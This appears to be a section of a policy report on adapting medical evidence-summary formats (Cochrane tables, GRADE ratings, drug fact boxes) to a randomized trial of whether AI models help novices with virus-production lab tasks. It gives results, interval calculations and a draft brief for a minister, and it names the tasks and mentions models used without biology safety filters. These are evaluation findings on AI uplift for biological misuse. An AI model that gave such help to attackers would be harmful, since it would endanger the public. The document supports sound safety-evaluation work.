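Each row of a summary-of-findings table covers one outcome, such as deaths or a side effect. The columns show the rate with and without the treatment, the ratio of the two rates, the number of people studied and a rating of how certain the evidence is. *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* treats the size of the effect and the confidence in it as the critical parts.

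The certainty rating comes from GRADE, the system whose terms Holst and colleagues tested on the public. Its four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were poorly run, produced conflicting or imprecise results, or tested something other than what the reader wants to know, or if some of the research probably went unpublished.

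*Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2015) cites an early trial of these tables. Among readers whose review included a table, 93 percent understood the result and 68 percent could find critical information, compared with 44 and 40 percent of those who had only the text. The trial must have been small, because a P-value of 0.003 for a gap as wide as 93 to 44 percent implies only 15 to 20 people in each group.

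Small details of a table's layout can greatly affect how well readers understand it. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial with 88 experts who were writing guidelines on preventing blood clots. When the table stated the period the risks covered, 58 percent correctly answered a question about that period, compared with 11 percent when a footnote stated it. When the table gave the difference between two risks, 95 percent correctly read the range of possible effects, compared with 54 percent when it gave only the risks. On most other questions, participants did about equally well with either version.

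Carrasco-Labra and colleagues then tested a new version on about 290 health professionals, guideline writers and researchers. They added a column for the difference in risk, put the reasons for each certainty rating next to the rating, and summed up each row in a short sentence under the heading "What happens". The share of readers who could state the difference in risk rose by 63 percentage points, and the share who understood the effect together with its certainty by 62. These gains are so large partly because the new table printed answers that readers of the old one had to work out. Officials are unlikely to do the subtraction either, so this is still a good reason to print the answers.

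### The drug facts box

A drug facts box gives the benefits and harms of one use of a drug side by side, in numbers. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it gives the rates of brain swelling and bleeding. The article, which Woloshin co-authored, reports that people in randomized trials understood more and made better-informed choices with a drug facts box than with standard drug information.

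Standard drug information is often long and contains different facts, so those results may owe as much to the content as to the layout. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, removed this problem by giving 2,305 UK residents the same facts, in either a fact box or prose, about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. People answered 12 questions with the information in front of them. The standardized difference in favor of the box was 0.39, which means the average box reader did better than about 65 percent of prose readers. About six weeks later, the difference in what people remembered was only 0.12.

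The box did not change which treatment people recommended or how much they trusted the information. Brick and colleagues had expected no change in decisions, because neither treatment was clearly right or wrong. This is mildly encouraging for a government report, since a neutral adviser should want a layout that improves understanding without pushing readers toward one answer.

An uplift trial can fill in only the harms side of a fact box. The benefits side would have to show what the model does for legitimate users, and the same result might belong on both sides. For example, helping a novice keep cells alive is useful in a teaching laboratory but harmful if the novice is planning an attack.

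### Summaries for health policymakers

Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, searched for experiments on whether summaries help officials. The 2018 review is the same team's second version and covers the same six randomized trials, so the two count as one body of evidence. Both conclude that summaries are probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that nobody knows whether they lead officials to use the evidence more. Only two of the six trials compared a summary with a full review or a database of reviews, and the others mostly compared one summary with another.

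The best evidence on actual use comes from a study of 108 Canadian public health departments. One group could search an online database of reviews, a second also received seven emails with relevant reviews and summaries, and a third received the emails and help from a specialist adviser. The emails did not increase how much the departments said they relied on research. The second group added 1.67 evidence-based policies or programs on average (interval 0.37 to 2.97), but the third group, which got the same emails, showed no clear change. An adviser seems unlikely to cancel out the benefit of the emails, so the second group's increase may have been due to chance.

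In a Kenyan trial, 77 health professionals answered questions no more accurately with a summary-of-findings table than with a full review, and 51 percent found the full reviews easier to read. Petkovic and colleagues appear to have misread this trial in 2018. They describe the odds of a correct answer as higher with the two kinds of summary, but report odds ratios of 0.59 and 0.66, which would mean lower odds. Both intervals include 1, so the trial does not establish a difference in either direction.

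Two other trials suggest that one summary will not suit everyone. After reading a policy brief on international development, many readers who had no opinion formed one, but those who already had an opinion did not change their minds. In the United States, state legislators said they were more likely to use a brief on breast cancer screening if it led with state-level data than if it led with a personal story (4.1 against 3.1 on a five-point scale). Their staff preferred the story, by 3.4 to 2.5. Only 35 percent of the people invited to the American trial responded, so this difference between legislators and staff needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

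Later research has added little. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues, 2022) found five trials with people who might help write medical guidelines, and three reported better understanding with newer formats. The paper also drew on interviews and focus groups to make 126 recommendations for writing summaries, of which only nine had support from both the trials and the qualitative studies.

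### A table for the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues' trial for Active Site fits the medical layout fairly well because it was randomized and had a clear main outcome. The upper part of its table would show who and what the team tested.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| People | 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods |
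| With models | Internet access plus Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models from mid-2025, without filters on dangerous biology questions |
| Comparison | Internet access only, with AI tools blocked |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions, June to August 2025 |
| Not tested | Later models, specialized biology tools, trained scientists, obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one project, dangerous organisms |

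The lower part would give the results, with successes per 1,000 people and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio | Certainty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 66 | 52 | 14 fewer (99 fewer to 69 more) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Low: only nine people finished | Models may have helped, hindered or made no difference |
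| Cell culture | 553 | 688 | 136 more (18 fewer to 281 more) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Moderate: interval just includes no effect | Models probably helped somewhat |
| Cloning | 184 | 156 | 28 fewer (149 fewer to 92 more) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Low: very wide interval | Unclear |
| Virus production | 118 | 182 | 63 more (52 fewer to 178 more) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Low: very wide interval | Unclear, may have helped |
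| Harm from a real attack | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | Unknown |

The interval for the main outcome depends on the formula. The simplest one uses the standard error of the difference:

√[(0.052 × 0.948) / 77 + (0.066 × 0.934) / 76] ≈ 0.038

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.014 gives a range from 88 fewer to 61 more per 1,000. This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed, so the table uses the interval from Hong and colleagues, who used a method that works better with small counts. Cochrane tables usually multiply the control group's rate by each end of the ratio's interval. That gives a different range, from 50 fewer to 107 more, because it treats the control group's 66 per 1,000 as exact and assigns all the uncertainty to the other group.

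Models might have added at most 61, 69 or 107 successes per 1,000, depending on the method used to calculate the range. All three ranges leave the direction of the effect uncertain. But an official who had decided that 100 extra successes would matter could reach a different conclusion from the third range, so a table should name the method it uses.

The certainty ratings are judgments. The rating isn't lowered for how the team ran the trial, since it was randomized and the grading was blind. The rating for the main outcome drops two levels for imprecision, because nine successes are compatible with both a large fall and more than a doubling. Another reviewer might lower it by only one. Petkovic and colleagues rated the evidence on how credible readers found policy briefs as moderate in 2016 and as low in 2018, although there were no new trials.

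The rating also depends on the question. "Low" applies to whether mid-2025 models helped novices finish these tasks. If a minister asks whether today's models make an attack more likely, the rating should be "very low", because the trial used older models and measured task completion rather than the likelihood of an attack.

### Three sentences for a minister

A short version could read:

> In a 2025 trial, about 5 in 100 beginners who could use AI models completed three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, compared with about 7 in 100 who had only the internet. Too few people finished to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference, and they could have added as many as 7 successes per 100 people. The trial used models that are now out of date and harmless materials, and it did not measure the risk of an attack.

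Some of these choices have good support, but several do not. For example, there is little reason to think "5 in 100" is clearer here than "5 percent". Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020) gave 245 Croatian students and patients summaries with results in one form or the other and found no difference in comprehension (*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*).

| Choice | Basis | Reason |
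|---|---|---|
| Give both success rates out of the same number | Expert guidance | *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends equal denominators |
| Use 100 instead of 1,000 | Expert guidance | People remember smaller denominators more easily |
| Write "in 100" instead of "percent" | Judgment | Buljan and colleagues found no difference |
| State the possible increase as a number of people | Trial evidence | Guideline writers read the range better when the table gave a difference |
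| Give only the upper end of the interval | Judgment | The lower end confuses readers, and the danger lies at the upper end |
| Leave out the ratio | Judgment | Ratios sway readers, but omitting this one hides a possible doubling |
| Put the limits in the text | Trial evidence, from a table | Guideline writers often missed a time period in a footnote |
| Stop at three sentences | Judgment | No trial compared lengths for this purpose |
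| Make no recommendation | Judgment | The decision also depends on costs and benefits that the trial did not measure |

Leaving out the ratio is the most debatable choice, because some ministers will care mainly about a possible doubling. An adviser could add the ratio in a fourth sentence or point to the table.

The short version works best when it is accompanied by the table and the full paper, in increasing order of detail. *Facilitating evidence uptake* describes a Canadian rule that calls for one page of key messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. In the Kenyan trial, health professionals rated a similar layered format as more useful and accessible than a full review alone, but they did not answer more questions correctly.

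### Where the medical layout fails

Attackers, unlike most diseases, can respond to a published trial. They can switch to a better model, combine several tools, or hire someone to do the step where the novices failed. The trial measured the average effect of giving people access for eight weeks, which may be a poor guide to what someone could do by choosing the best tool and trying for a year. Averages suit medicine because every patient's health counts, but a single successful biological attack could cause a disaster, so an uplift table might also need a row for the best performance in each group.

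An uplift table should carry an expiry date. A table about a drug can still be accurate after ten years because the drug is the same, but the set of models in the laboratory trial changed before the trial ended. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the final session. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. An expiry date of six months would match the interval at which the METR post proposed repeating such trials.

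Medical tables can also apply one ratio to patients at low, medium and high risk, using rates from health records. No comparable records exist for biological attacks, and multiplying a forecast of attack risk by this trial's ratio of 0.79 would wrongly suggest that AI makes attacks less likely. It is better to leave the row empty.

Finally, some results may be too dangerous to publish. The laboratory trial's advisory board, which included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorized publication. A similar review of another trial might not clear every result. Suppose a model made no difference to overall success but reliably got people past one difficult step. If the developer withheld the row for that step, the table would be misleading even though every remaining row was true.

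A public table should therefore keep a row for each withheld outcome, mark it "withheld", and cite an independent body's statement of the kind STREAM proposes. The row's label needs care too, because an attacker who saw the step named there would know to ask for help with it.
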